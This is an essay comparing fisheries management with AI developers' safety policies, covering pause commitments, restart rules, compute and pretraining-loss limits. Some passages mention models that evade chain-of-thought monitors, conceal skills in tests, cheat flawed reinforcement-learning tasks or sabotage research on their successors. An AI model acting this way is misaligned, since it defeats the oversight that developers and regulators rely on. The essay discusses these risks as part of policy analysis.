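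People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its commitments. A post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had irrevocably committed itself to the policy, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

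Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the promise openly, with a long explanation. That is more honest than quietly ignoring a rule, but the promise lasted 29 months and ended before Anthropic reached the higher levels of capability, where keeping it would have been hardest. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Fisheries ministers can change their rules too, but usually only through legislation or negotiations with other governments, which take time and give opponents a chance to object.

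### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing only those at "high" or lower. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 suggests this requirement constrains the company to some extent.

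OpenAI's leaders still have wide discretion. An internal safety group advises them, but they can decide without it and can accept whatever risk remains. A committee of the board can reverse their decisions. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirms the risks have really changed, says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

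One of OpenAI's two triggers for AI that improves itself, a fivefold speed-up in AI progress sustained for several months, probably comes too late. If "several" means four, AI will have made 20 months of ordinary progress before OpenAI has to stop. By then OpenAI may already be in the feedback loop that the trigger is meant to prevent. The other trigger, a superhuman AI research scientist, could come earlier, but OpenAI would have to recognise one using tests that are already running short of hard tasks.

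### How twelve companies' policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

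One criterion was a clear policy to stop development if safeguards prove inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50%, and the other eight got 25% or less. Anthropic earned its score with the promise it has since withdrawn. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Meta promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not count. No company had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would together keep the risk acceptable, which is roughly what management strategy evaluation does for a harvest rule.

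Some policies became weaker between versions. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds partly with an example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. In the next version, the company wrote only "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, which makes it much harder for an outsider to tell when it has crossed the threshold.

A rule meant to bind a company has to be specific enough for outsiders to notice when the company breaks it, and most of these policies do badly by that measure. The scores measure only what companies have written down, though, and a company with a vague policy could still be careful in practice. The scoring standard is also strict for such a young industry.

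The law can even encourage vague policies. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company that promises to pause at a definite point therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by promising only to "consider" a pause. The fine is small for a leading developer, so the effect may be slight, but lawmakers could remove the incentive by setting minimum requirements for the policies.

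### Why developers want to keep their discretion

Anthropic gave three main reasons for its 2026 rewrite. The first was that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

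Its second reason was that governments had shown little interest in AI safety, so a warning from one company was unlikely to lead to wider action. The third was that a company may be unable to build some safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, a company that could not meet such a standard would have had to stop until it could.

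Competition makes this harder to accept. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Amodei now wants legislation that would impose speed limits on all frontier developers, which would remove much of this objection.

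Uncertainty about where the threshold lies is a weaker argument for discretion than competition is. Fisheries managers cannot measure the size of a stock exactly either, so they usually act earlier and write down how sure they have to be. Anthropic likewise applied stronger biological safeguards without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. It could have kept the promise to pause on the same basis, although it would then have had to pause sooner and give up more.

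A developer has good reason to keep a rule open to revision as knowledge improves, particularly in a field where tests go out of date within months. But it can decide in advance how revisions will happen. For example, it could require several months' notice and an outside review, and forbid loosening a threshold it is already close to. That would leave it free to correct mistakes while making it harder to abandon the rule under pressure.

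### Permission to restart

A stopping rule also needs a condition for starting again. When Canada closed the northern cod fishery in 1992, the minister announced a two-year moratorium. The cod had not recovered after two years, and the moratorium lasted 32 years.

The 2024 reopening was possible mainly because the new, lower limit reclassified the stock as outside the critical zone, even though the stock had hardly grown since about 2017. The catch changed less than the announcement suggested, because a limited fishery was already taking up to about 13,000 tonnes a year and the new quota was 18,000. A year later the government raised the quota to 38,000.

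Conservation groups thought it was too early to reopen the fishery because the stock had stopped growing. According to internal documents that journalists later obtained, fisheries department officials had advised the minister against ending the moratorium. The union of inshore fishers objected because the 2024 decision gave offshore trawlers a share straight away, although governments had promised the first 115,000 tonnes of any renewed fishery to inshore fishers and Indigenous groups. Supporters could reply that the revised science was better than the old and that coastal towns had waited for three decades. Neither side could show that the other was wrong, because there was no agreed test for reopening.

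Norway was more careful with its spring-spawning herring, which collapsed in the 1960s. It closed the fishery, then reopened it with the aim of rebuilding the spawning stock to 2.5 million tonnes. Fishing mortality stayed at about 0.05, which removes roughly 5% of the fish a year, until the stock passed that level in the 1990s. Because the reopening was gradual, managers could watch how the stock responded before allowing more fishing.

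Fish breed while a fishery is closed, but a pause in AI training makes a model safer only if people use the time to build better safeguards, improve their tests or learn how the model works. A fixed period is therefore a poor condition for resuming. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks, and Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. That makes the release depend on safety as well as the date, but Anthropic, which wants to release the model, also decides whether it is satisfied.

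Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead ends when the company can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second condition is another gap, because development could resume when a rival caught up, even if nothing had become safer.

A better restart rule would name the missing safeguard or evidence when the pause begins. If a developer stopped because it could not detect sabotage by its own models, it might have to show that its monitoring catches a stated share of planted attempts, including types new to the monitoring team. Someone with no stake in the release would judge the result. The developer would then resume in small steps, as Norway did with herring, and test again after each one. It could still revise the dangerous capability threshold during the pause if it learned something new, but a higher threshold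 should not be enough on its own to restart training. Otherwise a developer could leave the danger zone just by moving the boundary, as Canada did with cod.

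## How often fish stocks collapse, and whether rules prevent it

Northern cod and Pacific sardine are famous because they collapsed, so they show how management can fail but not how often it does. In *The dynamics of collapse in world fisheries* (2005), Mullon, Fréon and Cury searched 50 years of catch records from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for collapses. They found 366 in 1,519 series, or nearly one fishery in four. The records contain no counts of fish, so a collapse here means a steep fall in the catch. The total works out to about 0.55% of fisheries collapsing each year, assuming that every series ran for the full 50 years and the risk was constant. The number of collapses had not dropped since the 1950s, which the researchers took as a sign that management had not improved overall.

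A third of the collapses followed a long, steady decline, and 45% followed several ups and downs. In the other fifth, about 77 fisheries, the catch stayed high and level for years and then fell suddenly. Mullon and colleagues reproduced these plateaus with a simple model in which boats take a growing share of the fish unnoticed and the stock breeds poorly once it is small.

Catches can stay level while a stock shrinks simply because boats take a growing share of the fish. Suppose a stock of 1 million tonnes grows by 15% each year and boats then take 200,000 tonnes. For nine years the catch stays the same while the share taken rises from 17% to 55%, so someone who followed only the landings would see no decline. In the tenth year, fewer than 200,000 tonnes are left to catch.

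### When a small catch is not a collapse

In 2006 Boris Worm and colleagues counted a species as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of the highest on record. By that definition, 29% of fished species had collapsed by 2003, and all of them would collapse by 2048 if the trend continued.

Catches also fall when a government tightens its rules, when buyers lose interest, or when officials start recording a species under another name. A closure that saves a stock looks the same in catch records as a collapse. Branch and colleagues (2011) therefore used biomass, the total weight of fish in a stock. They counted a stock as collapsed if its biomass was below 10% of the unfished level, or below 20% of the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. They concluded that 7–13% of stocks had collapsed.

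They also ran the catch-based method on random numbers with no trend and got almost the same results as from real catches. A fishery's catch can fall below a tenth of its peak only after the peak, so apparent collapses accumulate as the records get longer, even if the fish stocks are healthy. Some still defend using catch data because nobody has estimated the number of fish in most of the world's fisheries.

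The estimates differ partly because Mullon and colleagues counted fisheries that had collapsed at any time, while Branch and colleagues counted only stocks that were collapsed when they wrote. If 0.55% of fisheries collapse each year and each stays collapsed for 15 years, about 8% are collapsed at any given time.

| Fisheries counted | Definition of collapse | Share collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| World catch records (Mullon and colleagues) | Steep fall in catch | 24% at some time in 50 years |
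| World stocks (Branch and colleagues) | Biomass below 10% of unfished level | 7–13% around 2011 |
| 230 assessed stocks (Edgar and colleagues) | Biomass below 10% of historical maximum | 6%, or 10% if past bias continues |

### Small fish collapse too

*Unexpected patterns of fisheries collapse in the world's oceans* (Pinsky, Jensen and colleagues, 2011) found that up to twice as many fisheries had collapsed for small fish low in the food chain as for large predators. On land, by contrast, large animals and top predators are usually the most at risk. In stock assessments, the paper counted a collapse if biomass had ever dropped below 20% of the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. In catch records, it counted one if the catch stayed below about a tenth of its earlier highs. Pinsky's later work on 154 populations, summarised in *The potential impacts of exploitation on the ecological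 roles of fish species*, also found that fast-growing species were at greater risk.

The British fisheries scientist Simon Jennings stressed that modern fleets are powerful enough to collapse small species, even though these are less sensitive to fishing than large ones (*Nature* news story, reprinted in Scientific American, 2011).

A large stock also gives only limited protection against collapse. In herring, sardines and similar species, the number of young depends mostly on conditions at sea and only weakly on the number of adults, according to *Ten principles from evolutionary ecology essential for effective marine conservation*. A huge stock can therefore produce very few young the next year. Fishing seems to make these swings in numbers worse, since these species have collapsed more often and more deeply than natural changes in productivity would explain. Simulations suggest that cutting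 catches whenever the fish become scarce would prevent much of the damage and barely reduce the average catch.

### Whether management works

The stocks that scientists assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch, have done fairly well recently. Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2020) found in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* that on average these stocks were growing and had reached proposed target levels. In regions with less developed management, fishing rates were three times as high and stocks were half as abundant.

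Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, calculated the average in ten ways, for example by giving large stocks more weight or treating all stocks equally. Six of the averages met the targets and four did not. Up to 48% of individual stocks were still below their target biomass, down only a little from a peak of 57% in 2007. The average had hidden the many stocks that were below target, though such stocks are usually far from collapse. If assessments overestimate stocks as much as Edgar and colleagues found, the true position is somewhat worse.

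FAO's 2025 review covered 2,570 stocks, including many that earlier reviews had left out, and classed 35.5% as overfished. About 93% of stocks in the north-east Pacific were within sustainable levels, compared with 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

It is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to management, because countries that can afford yearly surveys usually also have working coastguards and other jobs for fishers. Van Santen (2024), in *Fisheries Governance*, judges the results of American fisheries law to be mostly positive and results in poorer countries to be worse, and argues that creating work outside fishing should have been the highest priority in those countries. The Mediterranean suggests that money is not enough, though, since France, Italy and Spain all fish there.

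Scientists also choose which stocks to assess. *Drivers and rates of stock assessments in the United States* reports that most American stocks have no assessment and that commercially valuable ones tend to get priority. Worldwide, about 80% of fisheries are unassessed, and by one estimate quoted in *Exploitation rates of two benthic resources across management regimes in central Chile*, 18% of those have collapsed. That is two or three times the collapsed share of the assessed stocks that Edgar and colleagues studied, but the estimate for unassessed fisheries is necessarily much rougher.

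Following the same stocks before and after the rules change is more informative. In 2021 Michael Melnychuk and colleagues did this with the management histories of 288 assessed fisheries. Fishing pressure dropped quickly after governments adopted rebuilding plans, and harvest control rules also helped reduce overfishing and rebuild stocks. The benefits grew as governments introduced more measures. A government may adopt a plan just when it becomes willing to act, so the plan itself may not have caused all of the improvement. Even so, this is the best evidence that rules help, because it doesn't depend on comparing rich countries with poor ones.

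### Snow crab in the Bering Sea

The eastern Bering Sea is in the north-east Pacific, the region that did well in FAO's review. Its snow crab fishery follows a yearly schedule set out by the Alaska Department of Fish and Game. Federal scientists survey the crab by trawl in summer, a federal council adopts an upper limit on the catch in early October, and the state then sets a quota for the season that opens on 15 October.

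In 2018 managers were looking forward to a huge generation of young crab, according to SeafoodNews' *Crab Closures, Cutbacks in Bering Sea*. By 2021 more than 10 billion crabs had disappeared. *The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab* (Szuwalski et al., 2023) linked the loss to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019. Many of the crabs probably starved, because snow crabs need about twice as much food at 3°C as at 0°C and a very large population had crowded into a smaller area. The water was not warm enough to kill them directly.

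Fishing can explain little of this loss. The largest quota of those years was 45 million pounds, or about 20,000 tonnes. A crab big enough to sell weighs more than a pound, so the quota allowed a catch of fewer than 45 million crabs, less than 0.5% of the number that vanished. Boats keep only large males, so they took a larger share of that group.

The managers also missed the collapse while it was happening. The government cancelled the 2020 survey because of the pandemic, and that autumn the state raised the quota from 34 million pounds to 45 million. The next survey, in 2021, found that the crabs were almost gone. The state cut the quota by 88%, to 5.6 million pounds, and then closed the fishery for two seasons.

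A wider buffer on the catch would hardly have helped because, as with Barents Sea capelin, it could not have changed conditions at sea. It might even have made things worse by leaving more crabs to compete for the same food.

Fedewa, Ryznar and colleagues (2026) describe a rapid recovery in total snow crab numbers in *A Bering Sea marine heatwave triggers unprecedented crab hybridization, challenging fisheries management*. But large males, the ones that sell, were still at historic lows in 2025, according to KMXT's *Alaska crab fishery shows signs of recovery after massive crash* (2025). The state had reopened the fishery in 2024 with a quota of 4.7 million pounds, which surprised many fishermen, according to KTOO's *In surprising move, Bering Sea snow crab fishery to reopen after* (2024). In 2025 it raised the quota to 9.3 million pounds, compared with the more than 320 million pounds that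 crabbers landed in 1991.

The heatwave also led to a surge in hybrids of snow crab and Tanner crab, a related species. These hybrids used to be rare, but in 2025 there were 13 times as many as the historical average. They made up 42% of commercial-sized males in the combined group of snow crab and hybrids, a share that had never before exceeded 10%. Fedewa and colleagues attribute the surge to the snow crab collapse, which removed a competitor or predator. The federal plan for setting catch limits has no provision for hybrids, so the state improvised. It set a base quota of 8.3 million pounds and added another million for boats to catch in the area with the most hybrids (Alaska Department of Fish and Game, *Bering Sea Snow Crab Season Opens October 15*, 2025).

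In 2026 the federal scientists proposed a smaller buffer. Alaska News' *The snow crab limit is going up. There aren't more crab* (2026) reports that they would set the maximum permitted catch 20% below the estimated overfishing limit, compared with 40% below in 2025 and 65% below in 2024. The maximum would rise by 13%, although the survey had found 29% less biomass of large males. These percentages imply that the overfishing limit itself had fallen by about 15%. The new maximum would also have exceeded the total weight of large males in the survey.

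Regulators had already replaced their full population model, because it was unreliable, with smoothed survey data that can't produce a forecast. Halving the buffer makes sense only if the simpler method is much more trustworthy than the old model. The state has been more careful than the federal limit requires. Its 2025 quota was 9.3 million pounds, about a third of the 26.6 million the federal limit allowed.

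Bering Sea crabbers got higher catch limits for the season that began in October 2026 (Reuther, 2026, *Bering Sea crabbers buoyed by increased catch limits this season*), but the snow crab stock is still not rebuilt. Projections put its recovery around 2029 or 2030, provided die-offs like those of 2018 and 2019 do not recur.

### Recovery once fishing stops

In a 2000 paper in *Nature*, Jeffrey Hutchings examined 90 stocks that had declined steeply and found little evidence of rapid recovery. Many stocks of cod, haddock and similar fish had barely recovered 15 years after losing 45% to 99% of their spawning biomass. Herring and their relatives did better. Boats kept fishing many of the depleted stocks, so slow recovery could mean that the stocks were damaged or that managers had not cut catches enough.

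In a 2013 paper in *Science*, Philipp Neubauer and colleagues, including Hutchings, found that stocks could recover quickly from moderate overfishing. After long and intense overfishing, recovery took longer and its timing was much harder to predict. At the fishing rates and stock sizes of the time, most of the world's depleted stocks were unlikely to recover at all. Cutting fishing early therefore helps stocks recover more than making the same cut later.

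A collapse typically lasts about five years in a small species and 15 in a large one, though some last for decades. The United States has rebuilt about 50 stocks since 2000, but van Santen judges that 30 years of effort to rebuild cod stocks have had only modest success.

Managers may also have to relearn how a stock behaves after it collapses. *Large biomass reduction effect on the relative role of climate*, an analysis of 54 stocks, found that many responded differently to their environment after a collapse, so recovery plans based on earlier knowledge can be wrong. The change in response varied too much between stocks to support a general rule.

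### What these failure rates mean for AI

An AI developer could use fisheries as a starting point for estimating its own chance of failure. Around a tenth of stocks are currently collapsed, and a larger share have collapsed at some time. Many of the managers of these stocks had yearly data, trained scientists and decades of practice, and could usually close the fishery and try again after a mistake. A developer that expects to do much better on a first attempt, with less data, should be able to explain why.

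But 10% is not the probability that an AI developer will cross a dangerous capability threshold. A yearly failure rate is useful when one year is much like the next, but each new frontier model is meant to be more capable than any earlier one. The fisheries figures also average over hundreds of stocks, many of which fail for separate reasons, whereas a few AI companies with similar training methods and tests could all make the same mistake at once.

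At a collapse rate of 0.55% a year, a single fishery has about a 10% chance of collapsing within 20 years. A government may be able to tolerate that risk if most stocks recover, but hardly anyone would accept the same risk of an irreversible catastrophe.

Some of the differences favour AI. A heatwave can destroy a stock that nobody is fishing, whereas a developer has to do something to make its model more capable. Counting fishery collapses with natural causes therefore overstates how often a careful developer would fail. Without knowing how large each difference is, nobody can convert the rate for fish into a rate for AI, or even tell whether the AI rate should be higher or lower.

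Fisheries whose catches stayed level until the stock collapsed are a more useful comparison. Twenty AI models released without a disaster are weak evidence that the next one is safe. Even if every release carried the same risk, that record would be compatible with a risk of up to 14% per release, because at that level 20 safe releases in a row would still happen one time in 20. The record is even weaker evidence if more capable models carry more risk, just as nine years of steady catches hid a rise in the share of fish taken.

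Alaska's managers missed one annual survey of snow crab while the stock was collapsing, and they raised the quota. A developer whose models improve substantially every few months could make the same mistake by skipping a single round of tests.

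## What to cap: computation, pretraining loss, capability or risk

Fisheries managers can use effort controls, which limit the number of boats, their size or their days at sea, or catch controls, which limit the tonnes of fish landed. Anyone who wants to keep AI below a dangerous level has a similar choice between limiting the computation that goes into models and limiting the capability or risk that results.

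A catch limit can be no more accurate than the stock estimate it is based on. It also gives crews that have filled their quota a reason to throw fish overboard or land them unreported. With effort controls, inspectors can track days at sea by satellite, and the catch falls automatically when fish become scarce because each day brings in less. The Faroe Islands switched from quotas to fishing days in 1996, partly because crews had been discarding and misreporting fish. Fishing mortality on cod still exceeded the target in most of the following years.

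### Boats that catch more every year

Effort controls rely on a simple relationship:

F = q × E

Fishing mortality (F) equals effort (E, for example in days at sea) times catchability (q), the fishing mortality that one unit of effort causes. A limit on E holds F down only if q stays the same. In practice, q rises as crews buy better sonar, engines and nets, a trend fisheries scientists call effort creep.

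*On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (Maria Lourdes Palomares and Daniel Pauly, 2019) collected 51 published estimates of how fast fishing power grows. Typical rates were 2–4% a year. At 3%, a fleet that always fishes the same number of days causes 34% more fishing mortality after ten years and twice as much after 23. To prevent this, managers would have to cut the number of days by about 3% every year. Studies of short periods tended to find faster growth, perhaps because researchers often study a fleet just after it has adopted a new technology.

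Creep also hides declines in the stock. Alf Ring Kleiven and colleagues (2022) compared old and modern traps by fishing for Norwegian lobster with both. The uncorrected catch per trap suggested that lobsters had become 8% more abundant over about 40 years. After correcting for better traps, the researchers found a 57% decline.

Fishers can also invest in whatever a rule doesn't limit. Boats in the salmon fishery of Bristol Bay, Alaska, are limited to 32 feet in length, so owners have built them wider and taller.

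### How quickly a compute cap loses its buffer

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap in the same way that better fishing gear weakens a limit on days at sea, but algorithms improve much faster than gear. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that, with better algorithms, reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth of the computation it took a year earlier.

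Suppose a regulator caps training runs at a tenth of the computation that would now produce a dangerous model. If efficiency grows g-fold each year, the time until a run at the cap can produce that model is:

t = log 10 / log g

If g is 6, the tenfold buffer lasts about 15 months (t = 1.29 years). A fishing fleet with 3% annual creep would take 78 years to make a tenfold gain.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. An earlier study, also led by Ho, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. At the study's range of five to 14 months per halving, the buffer would last 17 to 47 months. If efficiency were instead growing sixfold a year and AI doubled the pace, it would grow 36-fold a year and the buffer would last less than eight months.

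The regulator could keep lowering the cap, as fishery managers can cut fishing days, but if progress were sixfold a year, it would have to cut the cap by 83% a year. It would also need to know the rate of progress. If it assumed threefold progress and the true rate was sixfold, the buffer would still halve each year and be gone in 40 months.

Kaplan thinks computation may still be the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. A cap on all the computation a company uses for research would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress, but a cap on the size of single training runs would leave companies free to run thousands of small experiments.

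A limit on the computation used in a single training run may restrict few models. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap at that level would have allowed all of those models.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pretraining loss has an advantage over computation here because it falls whether a company improves its pretraining with more chips or better algorithms, so a limit on loss covers both. Pachocki proposed such limits on 22 November 2026. He believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compressing data, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. If so, a measure of compression such as pretraining loss would remain useful no matter how much of the development work AI took over.

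OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the average probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects new but still unknown abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which would correspond to about 50%.

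That range may be close. At the 2026 rate of decline that Cotra and Denain calculated, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

Pachocki wants developers to set a series of limits, each with its own milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects today's methods of checking a model's aims to work less well as loss falls, and models to recognise tests more often.

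A limit of this kind only needs to fall somewhere before the point where danger begins. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation from a few earlier advances, so a dangerous ability could appear sooner. The plan also does not define success. Unless developers specify, for example, how often a new monitor must catch misbehaviour, they could disagree about whether they had reached the milestone. Three OpenAI employees told critics that the company had not yet made a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim.

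### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index:

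| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A developer trying to stay below a dangerous level needs an upper bound.

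The gap is even clearer over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost all of the company's progress until late 2025. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have then.

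Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, much as a limit on boat length led Bristol Bay fishermen to use wider boats. He thinks this could make models more likely to act against people's intentions. If a reinforcement learning task has a flaw that lets a model score well by cheating, training rewards the cheating. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, says that Anthropic has thousands of these training environments and that there is evidence flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also says companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is.

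So besides loss, he would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors inside the companies to check these measures on unreleased models.

The overall score would come from something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Because it shares few results with the public index, scores from the two are not directly comparable, according to an online reference page, *Epoch AI*. Regulators would need every company to use the same version.

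These measures are more directly related to danger than loss is, but they are available later. Developers can watch the loss during pretraining and stop partway through, but nobody can measure a model's final capability until the rest of its training is done. Capability tests also have an elicitation gap, and a model that is good at evading monitors might conceal that skill in a test. So there is a good case for using loss to restrict pretraining, and the other measures to decide whether a company may continue training or use the resulting model.

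### Making the scores comparable and hard to fake

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even when two models predict equally well. Suppose two models have the same total loss on a passage (the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities they give its tokens), 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their models' average losses are 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing losses directly would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit.

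OpenAI's employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, since OpenAI and Anthropic now each use their own data. The text would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

The choice of text could affect the trend too. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the steep fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 is partly an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on code and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI's test set is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found similar results with code, web pages and other text for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That makes Ord's explanation somewhat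 less likely, though OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the developers of those models did.

Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, although it could be very capable. More subtly, a company could make its model give 10% of the probability at every step to a meaningless token. Every correct token would then get only 0.9 times its former probability, and the loss would rise by −log 0.9, about 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would score 0.81. The company could ignore the meaningless token when using the model, so it would lose no capability and gain the equivalent of eight months of progress at the 2026 rate.

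Davidmanheim thinks that pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, though he accepts that a company could easily worsen its score on a particular dataset on purpose. An auditor with access to the model could detect this by looking at the model's predictions, and could compare the reported loss with the figures the company's own researchers use. Capability scores have the same weakness, since a company can train a model to do badly on a test. Regulators will therefore need inspectors with access to the companies' systems, whichever measure they choose.

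### How much progress a loss limit would leave

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted this type of equation:

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Here c, the yearly improvement at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and a buffer of 13 points would last about two years instead of one.

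A real limit might slow progress less than this. The developers in the sample were free to improve both stages of training, but under a limit they would move money and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning might bring smaller gains once companies had made the easiest improvements. Ivanov isn't sure how far his result applies to closed models, and 19 models are a small sample.

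Research on pretraining would also continue under the limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use the time to find better ways of training models. If efficiency grew sixfold a year and regulators lifted the limit after two years, companies could train with 36 times as much effective compute on the same chips. Similarly, if owners keep improving their boats while a fishery is closed, the fleet returns with more catching power. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that the limit might end suddenly if a rival country stole the training methods developed under it.

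A developer that stopped at the limit for two years could therefore be much closer to danger when it resumed, even though its best pretrained model had not changed. To prevent this, a rule would have to slow research as well as restrict training runs.

### Limits on research, and on risk itself

In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, compared several ways of doing this. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computation to run existing models for customers. They see it as a stopgap while regulators prepare something better. Their other options differ mainly in what inspectors would have to check and what could still grow:

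| Quantity limited | What inspectors check | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per training run | Records of chip use | Capability, through better algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | Scores on shared, secret text | Capability, through reinforcement learning |
| Capability after training | Results of many tests | Abilities that the tests miss |
| Share of computation for research | How a company divides its chips | Research, as the company buys more chips |
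| Age of models used in AI research | Training dates and staff use | Danger from misuse by outsiders |
| Assessed risk | Models, safeguards and working practices | Risks that assessors underestimate |

In the version based on shares, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computation to run models for outside users and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. Inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. If it used that share to work on capabilities, it would then be giving the work to its competitors.

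These minimum shares are easy to check, but their effect fades as companies use more computation. Suppose a company that spent half its computation on developing stronger models must now spend no more than 5%, a tenfold cut. If its total computation triples each year, the 5% will match the original half in about 25 months, even without better algorithms. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Fisheries managers can similarly limit days at sea and reduce them when surveys show that boats are catching too much. This seems the most practical way to combine the two kinds of control, because inspectors can enforce the limit on inputs every day while slower and less certain tests show whether it is strict enough.

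Inspectors could build on existing measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computation, and also covers how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This weakens the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest model can. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is far too short to have a similar effect. A delay also gives people time to examine a model before it can sabotage the research that produces its successor.

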